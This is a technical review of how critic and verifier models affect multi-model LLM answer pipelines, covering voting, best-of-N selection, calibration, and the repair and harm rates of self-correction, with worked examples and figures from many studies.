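# Effects of critic and verifier models in multi-model LLM answer pipelines

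## What solvers, critics, verifiers and aggregators do

A large language model (LLM) produces fluent text whether or not its answer is right. A common remedy is to make several model calls on the same question. In a multi-model answer pipeline, one or more models, called solvers, propose answers. A critic describes what is wrong with a proposed answer, while a verifier returns a verdict or a score. The aggregator, which is a rule or a model, then produces the final answer, often with a stated confidence. One LLM can fill all of these roles under different prompts, and many pipelines leave some of them out.

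Every critic requires extra model calls, so the practical question is whether it provides any benefit that more solver calls or a better solver would not.

### One question through the pipeline

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems that many later experiments use. In one problem, Tina buys three 12-packs of soda for a party of six people, including herself. Three people drink three sodas each, two drink four each, and one drinks five. The task is to find how many sodas are left.

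Suppose three solvers work on this separately. Two return 14. The third works out 9, 8 and 5 for the three groups, adds another 3 for no visible reason, and subtracts the total of 25 from the 36 sodas to get 11. A critic reads all three answers and objects only to the third, because the groups of three, two and one already account for all six people and no one is left to explain the extra 3. The pipeline passes this objection to the third solver, which revises its answer to 14. The aggregator then receives three matching answers and reports 14 with high confidence.

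Any of these steps can fail. The critic may miss the stray 3 or object to a correct line. Detection means that the critic flags a wrong answer. Uptake means that the answer changes after the criticism. The change is a repair if it turns a wrong answer into a right one, and a harm if it turns a right answer into a wrong one.

*Collective Intelligence with Foundation Models* (2026) describes a working system of this kind. Three solvers, among them Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, write independent solutions. The critic, DeepSeek-R1-0528, looks for errors in each solver's best attempt and suggests refinements, and GPT-OSS-120B merges the revised solutions into one. The designers chose DeepSeek-R1-0528 partly because it was trained differently from the solvers.

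### Where the critic's output goes

In the soda example, the criticism went back to a solver. Designers also send criticism to a selection step or directly to the aggregator, and the same objection has a different effect in each case.

At a selection step, the critic's output is used to remove or rank answers without changing their text, so this step cannot supply a correct answer that no solver proposed. Cobbe and colleagues sampled 100 solutions to each test problem, had a trained verifier estimate the probability that each was correct, and returned the one with the highest score. When there is only one candidate, the critic's output determines whether the system answers at all. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), a verifier challenges weak steps in the solver's argument and then gives a structured verdict, which determines whether the system reports the answer or abstains.

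Written feedback can, at least in principle, lead to a better answer than any already produced. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) divides this process into an initial response, feedback on it, and a refined response that takes the feedback into account. Because the answer is revised, a bad objection can make a good answer worse as well as block it.

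On the third route, no model revises the answers, and the aggregator receives the criticism as evidence alongside them. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) tests a version in which an aggregator combines four outputs, from two solvers, a model that extracts facts, and a sceptic that points out pitfalls and alternative readings. In the paper's debate version, two models answer and criticise each other, and an aggregator produces the final answer from both the answers and the critiques.

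Real systems combine these routes. In the simulation software described in *An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations* (2026), two GPT-5 critics act as a gate on each subtask by voting Pass, Concern, Reject or Malicious. If the combined votes call for revision, a smaller model summarises the objections as feedback. If the votes still call for revision after the allowed retries, the system marks the subtask as failed. Microsoft's Researcher offers a choice of two arrangements, according to *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026). In Critique, a second model reviews and rewrites a report, and in Council, a judge model compares two independently produced reports.

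The gate came first, with the trained verifiers of 2021. *Enhancing LLM Problem Solving via Tutor-Student Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) reports that the feedback loop became popular in 2023 through Self-Refine, in which the same model alternates between solver and critic without further training. Multi-agent debate also dates from 2023. In the form that *Multiagent Finetuning* (2025) uses, several copies of a model answer, each receives a summary of the others' answers and responds again, and a majority vote over the last round decides the final answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (June 2026) describes a separate critic, alongside an orchestrator and workers, as a de facto standard.

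### Critics and verifiers

Papers use "critic" and "verifier" loosely. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) uses a verifier prompt that calls the model a critic, requires it to explain any flaws, and makes it finish with a fixed line declaring the solution correct or incorrect. The "Verifier Agent" in *Dr. MAS* (2026) must check every step and then approve or reject. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (V, Rathee and Anand, 2025) uses "verifier" as the general term, covering discriminative verifiers, which return scores, and generative verifiers, which write critiques or judgments. It also separates outcome verification, which checks only the final answer, from process verification, which checks the reasoning step by step.

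In a pipeline, it is useful to distinguish outputs by what the next step can do with them. A selection step needs only the verdict. A solver can do little with a bare "reject" except try again, but it can use an objection to the extra 3 to find the line to change. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) defines a critique more strictly, as a claim about an answer together with a witness, meaning evidence sufficient for a verifier to evaluate the claim. A witness might be a counterexample, a failing test or an internal contradiction; in the soda problem it is the headcount. A critique defined this way can itself be checked, which matters because critics also make mistakes.

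Critics and verifiers sometimes accept wrong answers and sometimes reject correct ones. In *ProofCouncil* (2026), a system for open mathematical problems, a critic decided whether to accept draft proofs. On one problem it accepted a proof that human referees later rejected because the proof relied on a technical assertion that the cited references did not establish. On another it rejected the solution at every stage, though the referees judged the output correct up to minor revisions. A single accuracy figure doesn't show which of these errors a verifier tends to make, so both the false-acceptance rate and the false-rejection rate are needed.

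In a hypothetical pipeline, a solver answers 60% of questions correctly, and a verifier accepts 90% of the solver's right answers and 30% of its wrong ones.

### Opinions and external checks

Self-correction means that a model revises its own answer. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) call self-correction intrinsic when the model relies only on its own capabilities. They call feedback from people, other models or tools external. They don't name self-correction that relies on external feedback, but "externally prompted" is a convenient term.

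External feedback is too broad a category for some purposes, because it includes both the opinions of other LLMs and the results of running tests. Another LLM's objection is only as good as the model that produced it, whereas the result of running a program against test cases does not depend on whether any model finds the code convincing. Kamoi and colleagues list code interpreters, symbolic reasoners, proof assistants and search engines among the external tools and knowledge sources that researchers have used for feedback.

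The term "verifier" also obscures whether a checker has access to the correct answer. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) uses it for exact string matching, a checker for mathematical expressions, code execution and a Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct judge. The judge receives the correct answer along with the model's answer, so it mostly compares the two. A critic in a deployed pipeline has no answer key and must work out for itself whether the solution is correct.

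Using an answer key can make self-correction appear to improve accuracy when it would otherwise reduce it. Huang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 review and revise its answers to GSM8K problems. When the key stopped the loop as soon as an answer was correct, accuracy rose from 75.9% to 84.3%. When the model had to judge for itself whether to keep its answer, accuracy after two rounds was 74.7%. The key had prevented the model from revising correct answers, and the model was bad at judging which answers to keep. Those are 2023 models, and *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) reports gains from both intrinsic correction and external resources, with steadier gains from the latter. An answer key can still distort results in the same way with newer models.

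External checks have errors of their own. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a unit test that misses a mistake because it rests on the same false assumption as the code it tests. Answer keys can also be wrong. The reference solution that Cobbe and colleagues print for the soda problem contains the stray 3 and gives 11 as the final answer, although 36 minus 22 is 14. An exact match against that key would record the revision from 11 to 14 as a harm. Cobbe and colleagues estimate that fewer than 2% of their problems contain breaking errors. That hardly matters for a solver that scores 60%, but it matters more for one like GPT-4, which scored 95.5% before any correction in the Huang experiments, because faulty keys could account for a fair part of its remaining "mistakes".

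### Majority voting and equal computation

The basic alternative to using a critic is to ask the same solver again. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, sample many solutions to one question with some randomness, discard the reasoning, and return the most common final answer. With 40 samples per question, this raised the GSM8K score of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4% without a second model, extra training or criticism. The method needs final answers that a program can compare, such as numbers or option letters, so it does not carry over directly to essays.

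An answer can win the vote without a majority. Suppose 16 of 40 samples give the correct answer, 14, nine give 11, and the other 15 are spread over a dozen different numbers. The vote returns 14, though most samples are wrong. Voting can fail when wrong answers cluster. If this solver is prone to the slip with the stray 3, 11 may win, and more samples will only make the wrong result more stable. These are the questions on which a critic can improve on a vote, if it can recognise good reasoning behind an unpopular answer.

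A fair test gives both methods the same resources. The soda pipeline made eight calls (three solver, three critic, one revision and one aggregation), so it should be compared with a vote over eight samples. Kamoi and colleagues require anyone claiming that self-correction beats other methods to compare it with strong baselines that use a similar amount of computation. Huang and colleagues found that debate on GSM8K did worse than a plain vote over an equal number of responses.

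Tran and Kiela compared systems at equal budgets of thinking tokens, the units of text that a model uses for intermediate reasoning. They tested Qwen3, DeepSeek and Gemini 2.5 models on questions that chain several facts together. With 100 tokens, too few for useful reasoning, their debate system averaged 37.0% and a single model 29.0%. With 500 tokens, debate averaged 38.0% and the single model 39.0%. They report that the single model was the best system, or statistically level with the best, at every budget above the smallest. The matching was imperfect because Gemini's visible reasoning in a single call tended to stop well short of the requested budget.

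Tran and Kiela also argue from theory that processing the context cannot add information about the answer. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything available to a single model, and M the messages that a multi-agent system computes from C and passes on. Then I(Y;M) ≤ I(Y;C), where I measures how much information one quantity gives about another. This result applies to a model that makes the best possible use of C. Actual models use long or noisy contexts imperfectly, and Tran and Kiela expect multi-agent systems to catch up in those cases. The inequality also does not apply to a critic that runs code, since the result of the run was not in C.

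Even when computation is equal, a gain may arise because the critic is a stronger model than the solver and ignores the draft, answering the question afresh. Ning, Li and Yu (2026), in *Revision or Re-Solving?*, call this re-solving. Where it explains the gain, sending the question directly to the stronger model may be enough.

### Calibration and ranking

Many pipelines report a confidence with an answer, which is the model's stated probability, in words or numbers, that the answer is right. Confidence is calibrated if it matches accuracy, so that 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are correct. The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE), which groups answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighting each bin by its number of answers. If 35 of 50 answers at 90% confidence are right,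 and 30 of 50 at 60% confidence are right, the gaps are 20 points and zero, and the ECE is 10 points.

A system can have a low ECE even if its confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) gives the example of a system that is right 60% of the time and attaches a confidence of 0.6 to every answer. The system is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for choosing between two answers.

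AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures that second ability. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as the probability that a randomly drawn right answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than random guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so raising them all by the same amount leaves it unchanged, as *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out. The same is true of lowering them. A critic that lowers an overconfident solver's confidence by the same amount on every answer can therefore improve calibration without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

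In practice, too, a model's calibration can improve without its confidence ranking answers any better. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen3-8B with a reward for correct answers and a penalty for the squared gap between confidence and correctness. ECE fell during training, but AUROC did not rise, because the model kept moving between a few frequently used confidence values. Yona and colleagues simulated the effect of weak ranking in a well-calibrated model with a 25% error rate and an AUROC of 0.71. Reducing errors to 5% by withholding low-confidence answers also meant withholding 52% of the correct answers.

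## Using a verifier to choose among answers

A pipeline selects an answer by sampling the solver N times on the same question, having the verifier score each answer, and applying a fixed rule to the scores. Different rules can select different answers from the same scores.

Suppose five samples on the soda problem give 11 three times and 14 twice. The verifier scores the three solutions that end in 11 at 0.95, 0.2 and 0.1, and the two that end in 14 at 0.9 and 0.8. A plain vote returns 11. Best-of-N, which keeps the highest-scoring solution, also returns 11, because the verifier badly overrated one solution. Another rule accepts every solution that scores at least 0.5 and draws one at random, which gives 14 two times out of three. Score-weighted voting adds up the scores behind each final answer and returns 14, by 1.7 to 1.25.

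### Coverage and the selection gap

Selection only chooses among existing answers, so its accuracy can't exceed coverage, the chance that at least one of the N answers is right. If each draw is right with probability p, independently of the others, coverage is 1 − (1 − p)^N. For a question with p = 0.2, ten draws give 89% coverage.

*Large Language Monkeys* (2024) found that the share of problems solved by at least one sample kept growing as the number of samples rose over four orders of magnitude. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of software issues whose fixes a program can check, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the issues with one sample and 56% with 250. In domains without such a check, results from voting and from reward models (models trained to score answers) levelled off after several hundred samples.

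In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025) generated 100 answers per question with Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on four benchmarks in mathematics, science and general knowledge. Coverage, the share of questions with at least one right answer, averaged 91.9%. Majority voting chose a right answer 72.2% of the time, a gap of 19.7 points. Part of that gap may reflect luck, because most of these benchmarks are multiple-choice, and ten random guesses among four options will include the right one 94% of the time.

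### The share of accepted answers that are right

The hypothetical solver described earlier answers 60% of questions correctly, and its verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, 60 are right and the verifier accepts 54 of them. It also accepts 12 of the 40 wrong ones. That makes 66 accepted answers, of which 54, or about 82%, are right. With p for the solver's accuracy, t for the acceptance rate of right answers and f for that of wrong ones, the general formula is:

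share right among accepted = p·t / (p·t + (1 − p)·f)

If the same verifier checks 100 answers from a solver that is right only 20% of the time, it accepts 18 right answers and 24 wrong ones, so the share of accepted answers that are right falls to about 43%. Acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is right by t/f, the rate at which the verifier accepts right answers divided by the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. That ratio is 3 here, so odds of 3 to 2 become 9 to 2, while odds of 1 to 4 become only 3 to 4. To reach 82% with the weaker solver, the ratio would have to be 18. If t stayed at 0.9, the verifier could then accept only 5% of wrong answers.

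### Why more samples stop helping

With p = 0.2, the verifier accepts 42% of all draws. The chance that it accepts none of ten draws is less than 1%, so the system nearly always has an answer to return. But each accepted answer has only a 43% chance of being right, regardless of which draw it came from. Coverage, the chance that at least one draw is right, is already 89% after ten draws. Drawing more samples raises coverage but not the 43%. At this p, the 43% rises only if the verifier accepts right answers at a higher rate (t) relative to wrong ones (f). A proof checker that never accepts a wrong proof has f = 0, so every proof it accepts is right.

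Best-of-N differs a little because taking the top score from a larger pool works like a stricter threshold. It keeps improving with N only if right answers make up a growing share of the answers at the top of the scale. Wrong answers that the verifier scores as highly as any right one limit the accuracy of this rule too. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) covers the general case, in which coverage and the verifier's trade-off between t and f together determine how far a sampling method falls short of the best possible one.

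Real question sets mix easy and hard questions, which can make the returned answers less reliable as more samples are drawn. Suppose the 60% solver is always right on half the questions and right 20% of the time on the other half. With one draw per question, the system returns right answers to 54% of questions, wrong answers to 12%, and no answer to the rest. If it redraws until the verifier accepts something, it returns right answers to 71% and wrong answers to 29%. The share of returned answers that are right falls from 82% to 71%, because nearly all the late acceptances come from hard questions. If a wrong answer does twice as much harm as a right one does good, a single draw is better.

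Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this effect on short programming tasks. They took programs that had passed a benchmark's standard unit tests and ran them against a much larger hidden set of tests. Programs from weaker models failed the larger set more often, so weaker solvers had both a lower p and more errors that the verifier missed. For some models, accuracy among the passing programs, which is the most that unlimited attempts could achieve, stayed below what GPT-4o achieved in a single attempt. When they applied a penalty for each faulty program accepted, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even with no penalty for computation, and with a high enough penalty it was zero for some models. A subset of tasks with poor tests accounted for much of the effect. The verifiers were tests written by people, and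 LLM judges may have quite different error rates.

### Hard questions and strong solvers

The examples above held t and f constant while p fell. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens to t and f in practice. Fourteen open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and GPT-4o, acted as both solvers and verifiers on about 4,400 questions in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. Each verifier reasoned in writing before giving a verdict.

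Verifiers accepted fewer right answers on harder questions, while their rate of accepting wrong ones showed no clear trend. Hard questions therefore lower both p and t. If t drops to 0.6 in the example with p = 0.2, the share of accepted answers that are right falls again, from 43% to 33%. The drop in t occurs because verifiers tended to work out their own solution and compare it with the given one, so a verifier that got the problem wrong would reject a right answer. On the hard problems, 39.1% of the false rejections contained such a solving mistake.

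The false-acceptance rate, f, depended much more on which model wrote the answer. As a verifier, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers from Llama-3.1-8B (f = 0.32) but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B (f = 0.83). With f = 0.83, even a verifier that accepts every right answer would raise accuracy only from 60% to 64%. Zhou and colleagues found that weak solvers make surface errors such as self-contradictions, while strong solvers carry an early mistake through an otherwise coherent argument. The pattern also held for reasoning models.

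A verifier is most useful with a weak or middling solver. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, using GPT-4o to filter answers shrank the gap between Gemma2-9B and the larger Gemma2-27B from 10.3 points to 2.5. With strong solvers, and on very easy or very hard problems, GPT-4o as the verifier improved results little more than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B did, and neither added more than about 10 points. These gains are measured against a single random answer, which is easier to beat than a vote among several answers.

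### Single scores, written reasoning and pooled verifiers

Score-only verifiers take little compute to run, while a generative verifier may produce more text than the solution it checks. The generative verifier's score is often the probability it assigns to a final "Yes", averaged over several separately generated evaluations.

Averaging repeated checks reduces random errors, but not mistakes the verifier makes every time. Suppose the hypothetical verifier checks each answer twice and accepts it only if both checks pass. If the two checks err independently, the acceptance rate falls to 0.81 for correct answers (t) and 0.09 for wrong ones (f). When 20% of candidate answers are correct (p = 0.2), the share of accepted answers that are correct then rises from 43% to 69%. If the second check repeats the first one's errors, that share stays at 43%.

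*When To Solve, When To Verify* (Singhi, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) reports that generative verifiers trained on worked examples of checking needed up to 16 times less computation to reach the same accuracy as verifiers that were only prompted. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports that finer score scales, repeated evaluation and judging criteria one at a time improved best-of-N selection on long tasks, such as those with tool use and code execution.

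Verifiers that return only a score tend to do worse alone but work well combined with a vote. Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, found that this hybrid beat generative verification at the same computing budget by up to 15.3% on AIME2025, a set of competition mathematics problems. This is probably because the scorer uses little compute, leaving most of the budget for more samples, and the vote reduces the effect of any one bad score.

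A third option is to pool many weak verifiers. Saad-Falcon and colleagues had 33 reward models and LLM judges available, but averaging the scores of ten leading reward models selected a right answer only 69.1% of the time, compared with 72.2% for a plain vote. Individual verifiers' success rates differed by as much as 37.5 points, and a simple average weights the poor ones as heavily as the good ones.

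Their system, Weaver, instead estimates how reliable each verifier is, and it needs correct labels for only about 1% of the questions. It converts all scores into accept or reject votes, drops verifiers of low quality, and looks at how often pairs of the remaining ones agree. If the errors of two verifiers are independent once it is known whether the answer is right, then:

P(both accept) = p·t₁·t₂ + (1 − p)·f₁·f₂

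Weaver can observe the left side directly and estimates p from the labelled questions. With enough pairs of verifiers, it can solve the equations for approximate values of each verifier's t and f. It then applies Bayes' rule, multiplying the odds that an answer is right by t/f for each verifier that accepts it and by (1 − t)/(1 − f) for each that rejects it.

Weaver raised accuracy to 87.7%, which is 4.2 points below coverage and 1 point above the 86.7% that OpenAI's o3-mini scored answering once. There are reasons for caution about the size of this gain. Verifiers share errors, although Weaver assumes their errors are independent, and Saad-Falcon and colleagues attribute the shrinking benefit of each added verifier to common biases on hard questions. They also explored fitting Weaver separately to questions grouped by their observed ratio of right to wrong answers. A deployed system cannot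 observe that ratio, so if the headline results depend on this step, they overstate what such a system would achieve.

Weaver also used far more computation than the vote it beat, but the vote would probably still have lost with more computation, since voting levelled off at about 4 to 8 exaFLOPs per question (one exaFLOP is 10^18 arithmetic operations), while Weaver kept improving up to 512. A 400-million-parameter model trained to imitate Weaver's scores kept about 98% of Weaver's performance with a small fraction of the computation for verification.

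### Selection and voting at equal cost

Comparisons at the same number of samples favour verifiers because they leave out the computation used for checking. On problems from the MATH competition set, Singhi and colleagues found that a trained verifier matched a vote while using a quarter as many solutions. When they also counted the computation used for verification, the same verifier needed eight times as much computation as the vote to match it. If checking a solution takes λ times as many tokens as writing it, then S solutions with V checks each use S(1 + λV) units of computation. With λ = 2, eight solutions with 32 checks each use 520 units, the same as a vote over 520 samples.

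The table gives their results for several models, with computation as a multiple of what voting used.

| Solver and verifier | Questions | Computation to match voting | Gain over voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained verifier | MATH | 8× | 3.8% at 128× |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, trained verifier | MATH | 64× | 5.4% at 512× |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained verifier | AIME 2024 | 16× | Nearly double at 256× |
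| Llama-3.3-70B, prompted verifier | MATH | 4× | 1.7% at 64× |
| QwQ-32B, prompted verifier | AIME 2025 | 4× | 2.5% at 16× |

In the main experiment, voting stopped improving at around 128 samples, and the verifier outperformed it only at budgets where more votes no longer helped. The verifier's advantage was largest on the hardest MATH problems, at up to 30% in relative terms. This is compatible with the low ceiling on hard questions, where accepted answers are still often wrong but the vote is wrong even more often. Some gains are very small in absolute terms. Singhi and colleagues used 128 MATH problems, so a gain of 1.7% is about two problems.

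The balance between generating solutions and checking them also matters. For Llama-3.1-8B, the best number of solutions grew roughly as the budget to the power 0.57, and the best number of checks per solution grew roughly as the budget to the power 0.39. Both numbers should therefore increase with a larger budget, but the number of solutions should increase faster.

A verifier can also be used to decline questions. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues, 2026) compares this use with voting. Its system rewrites a solution as a chain of small steps and answers only if LLM judges accept every step. With Qwen3-14B as solver and judge, the system answered 35% of attempts on 100 graduate-level science questions, and 87.6% of those answers were right, compared with 56.3% of the solver's first answers. Voting can also decline questions, by answering only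 when enough samples agree. A vote over eight samples, which used about as many output tokens as the verifier, also answered 35% of the questions, and 82.9% of those answers were right. The difference of 4.8 points has a 95% interval from −8.2 to 18.5, so the experiment does not settle which method is better. A vote over 30 samples, which used 1.57 times the verifier's total tokens, answered 41% of the questions, and 92.7% of those answers were right.

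Some refusals happened before a judge saw the answer. In a separate diagnostic run, 52 of 88 completed problems ended this way because the system could not put the solution into valid steps.

Samples can also be split between two solvers. In *Do We Truly Need So Many Samples?*, Chen, Xun and colleagues (2026) divided up to 16 samples between GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and a vote reached 80% on MATH. Choosing answers by the scores of a 72-billion-parameter reward model raised this to 84%, compared with 82% for the better single solver with the same reward model. With few samples, adding the second solver helped about as much as adding the reward model. On MathBench, a two-solver vote over five samples scored 78.7%, and one solver with six samples and the reward model scored 78%. The comparison counts only samples, so it leaves out the compute used by the large reward model.

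Even at equal cost, a verifier's gain over voting partly reflects its own skill at the task, as *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) points out.

### When a plain vote wins

On a single question, let w be the share of the solver's answers that go to the most common wrong one. With many samples, a plain vote is right whenever p is larger than w. A vote that counts only accepted answers is right whenever p·t is larger than w·f, so the wrong answer wins only if it is more than t/f times as common as the right one. With the hypothetical verifier, a right answer with a 20% share can beat any wrong answer with a share below 60%. *Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) shows more generally that the accuracy of both plain and weighted votes converges as samples accumulate, and that the weighted vote has the higher limit if the reward model scores right solutions higher on average.

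Choosing an accepted answer at random ignores how many samples gave each answer, so it can be less accurate than a majority vote even with a decent verifier. If each sample has probability p = 0.6 of being right, a vote over enough samples is right almost every time, while a random accepted answer is right 82% of the time. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) reports separate results for questions on which most samples were right. Voting was nearly perfect on these questions, and the verifier added nothing.

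Close votes leave more room for improvement. *When Verifiers Vote Backwards under Verdict Substitution* (2026) examined panels of seven mathematics answers in which the leading answer was at most two votes ahead. Replacing one vote with a strong verifier's own answer raised accuracy by 15.0 points, compared with 4.5 points for one more draw from the original solver. The verifier was in effect another solver, so the result is mainly evidence of where a better vote matters, and less of the value of checking.

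Agreement among samples does not reliably show when the leading answer is wrong. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested a rule that used agreement among the first eight samples to decide whether to draw more, with small Qwen and Llama models answering hard science questions. The rule reached accuracies of 36.8% and 31.2%, practically the same as always voting over 64 samples. It saved computation but did not identify the questions on which the vote was wrong.

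A verifier can help with those questions only if it is good enough to overrule the majority, and small models judging their own answers are not. In *Sample More, Reflect Less*, Mirzaei (2026) drew eight answers per question from Qwen2.5 models on two mathematics benchmarks, then compared the same model's pick of the best answer with a majority vote over the eight. For the models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, the majority vote scored 5.3 to 17.3 points higher. For the 7-billion-parameter model, it scored 2.0 and 1.3 points higher, and both 95% intervals included zero. The models' picks matched the majority on most questions and were less accurate than the majority on the rest. The smallest model picked whichever answer came first about three-quarters of the time, so much of its disagreement with the majority may have had little to do with mathematics.

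## When criticism corrects answers and when it spoils them

Sending criticism back to a solver can produce a right answer that no solver had proposed, which selecting among existing answers cannot do. It can also lead the solver to replace a right answer with a wrong one. Whether accuracy rises depends on how often each happens and how many answers were right to begin with.

### Repair and harm rates

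Let A be the share of answers that are right before the criticism. The harm rate h is the share of those right answers that become wrong, and the repair rate r is the share of the wrong answers that become right. Then:

new accuracy = A(1 − h) + (1 − A)r

Suppose criticism corrects 20% of a solver's wrong answers and spoils 5% of its right ones. If the solver starts at 50% accuracy, it gains 10 percentage points from the corrections and loses 2.5 from the spoiled answers, ending at 57.5%. If it starts at 80%, it gains 4 points and loses 4, so its accuracy doesn't change. If it starts at 95%, its accuracy falls to about 91%. A more accurate solver needs a more careful critic because fewer of the solver's answers can be corrected and more can be spoiled.

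Suppose a critic corrects a share r of wrong answers and spoils a share h of right ones. Accuracy rises only if r/h is larger than A/(1 − A), the odds that an answer was right before the criticism. Reitich (2026) calculates in *Correction and Corruption* that r must be more than three times h at 75% accuracy, and more than 19 times h at 95%. A critic that spoils more than one in 19 right answers will therefore lower the accuracy of a 95% solver even if it corrects every error.

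More rounds don't remove the problem. If r and h stay constant, accuracy moves towards r/(r + h) from either side, which is 80% in the example. The solver that starts at 50% rises to 57.5%, 63.1% and 67.3% over three rounds, while the solver that starts at 95% falls towards 80%. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) shows that accuracy approaches 100% only if the model never spoils a right answer. Even then, 100% is optimistic, because the errors that survive several rounds are probably the ones the model can't repair.

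A model's repair rate r and harm rate h can change from one pipeline to another, so harm rates measured on one pipeline may be a poor guide to another. Reitich had Llama 3.2 solve 500 arithmetic problems, first alone and then with a worked solution from Mistral. With the worked solution, Llama corrected 32 of its 81 wrong answers but spoiled 114 of its 419 right ones, and its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. When the roles were reversed, Mistral corrected 263 wrong answers and spoiled 10 right ones, and its accuracy rose from 34.6% to 85.2%. These models saw worked solutions rather than critiques, but repairs and harms are counted the same way. In a programming test, a model broke 28 of 357 working programs when revising them, and 100 when it also received material that another model had written.

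### Self-correction in 2023

Early evidence on models that review their own answers was mostly negative. In experiments by Huang and colleagues, GPT-4's accuracy on 200 GSM8K problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of self-correction, and to 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5 fell from 75.8% to 38.1% in one round on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options in that test look relevant to the question, so asking the model to look for problems pushes it towards another option. The size of the drop also depended on the prompt's wording. Llama-2 fell from 62.0% to 43.5% on GSM8K when the prompt asked for "any serious problems", but only to 58.0% when it asked the model to verify the answer and explain.

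A strong solver leaves few errors to correct. GPT-4 started with 191 right answers and nine wrong ones, and had 183 right after one round. Reitich notes that these totals allow anything from no wrong answers corrected and eight right ones spoiled to all nine corrected and 17 spoiled. Even with every error corrected, spoiling ten right answers would have lowered the total.

Some earlier gains from self-correction depended on a weak prompt for the first attempt. Huang and colleagues reran a published self-correction method with its original prompts on a writing task with set constraints, and the score rose from 53.0 to 61.1. When they wrote a better prompt for the first attempt, the model scored 81.8 without correction, and self-correction lowered that to 75.1.

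Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, tested finding mistakes separately from fixing them. They collected step-by-step solutions by Google's PaLM 2 to five kinds of puzzle, such as sorting words and tracking objects as people swap them. Human annotators or a program marked the first faulty step in each solution. GPT-4, the best of the five models tested, identified the right step 52.9% of the time. The researchers then told PaLM 2 which step was wrong. It rewrote that step, making up to eight attempts to produce a different one, and continued from there.

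On the object-tracking puzzles, this corrected 44% of wrong answers and spoiled 6.7% of right ones. Tyen and colleagues calculate that these rates would raise a solver's accuracy from 50% to 68.6%, but would lower it from 99% to 92.8%. The second projection is uncertain because the 6.7% rate is based on only 45 right answers, three of which were spoiled. Redoing a randomly chosen step also corrected 20% of wrong answers, so nearly half the corrections might have happened without knowing where the mistake was.

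In simulations with imperfect error-finders, repair rates overtook harm rates on most tasks once the error-finder gave the right location about 60–70% of the time. That is the break-even point for a solver with 50% accuracy, and a more accurate solver would need an error-finder that is right more often.

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) later gave three models hints about where their errors were, and the hints hurt all three. This is compatible with Tyen and colleagues' result because they used the true error locations, whereas a model generated these hints, and a wrong hint directs the solver to a step that was already correct.

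### Reasoning models reviewing their own work

Reasoning models do much of their self-correction in the long working they write before they answer. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) planted errors in models' reasoning and found that even models without reasoning training could recover from them within the same output. A separate review comes after this self-correction, so it starts from a higher A, and the errors that remain are probably ones the model has already failed to notice.

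In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, the strongest of three models, a DeepSeek model, got 30 of 500 hard word problems wrong and corrected 17% of those errors, or about five problems. The two weaker models corrected 1.6 to 1.7 times that share of their own errors, though the comparison is rough because five problems is a small number. Spoiling five of the DeepSeek model's 470 correct answers would cancel the benefit of its corrections.

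*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) reports the broadest recent test, with 29 open-weight models, some of them reasoning models. The tasks were BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), GSM8K, and Corr2Cause, which asks whether a causal claim follows from stated correlations. A second pass lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and task, including 20 of the 28 on BoolQ. The table shows some of the results for which Zhang gives full counts.

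| Model | Questions | Accuracy before | Repair rate | Harm rate | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | Corr2Cause | 64.2% | 26.5% | 3.4% | +7.3 |
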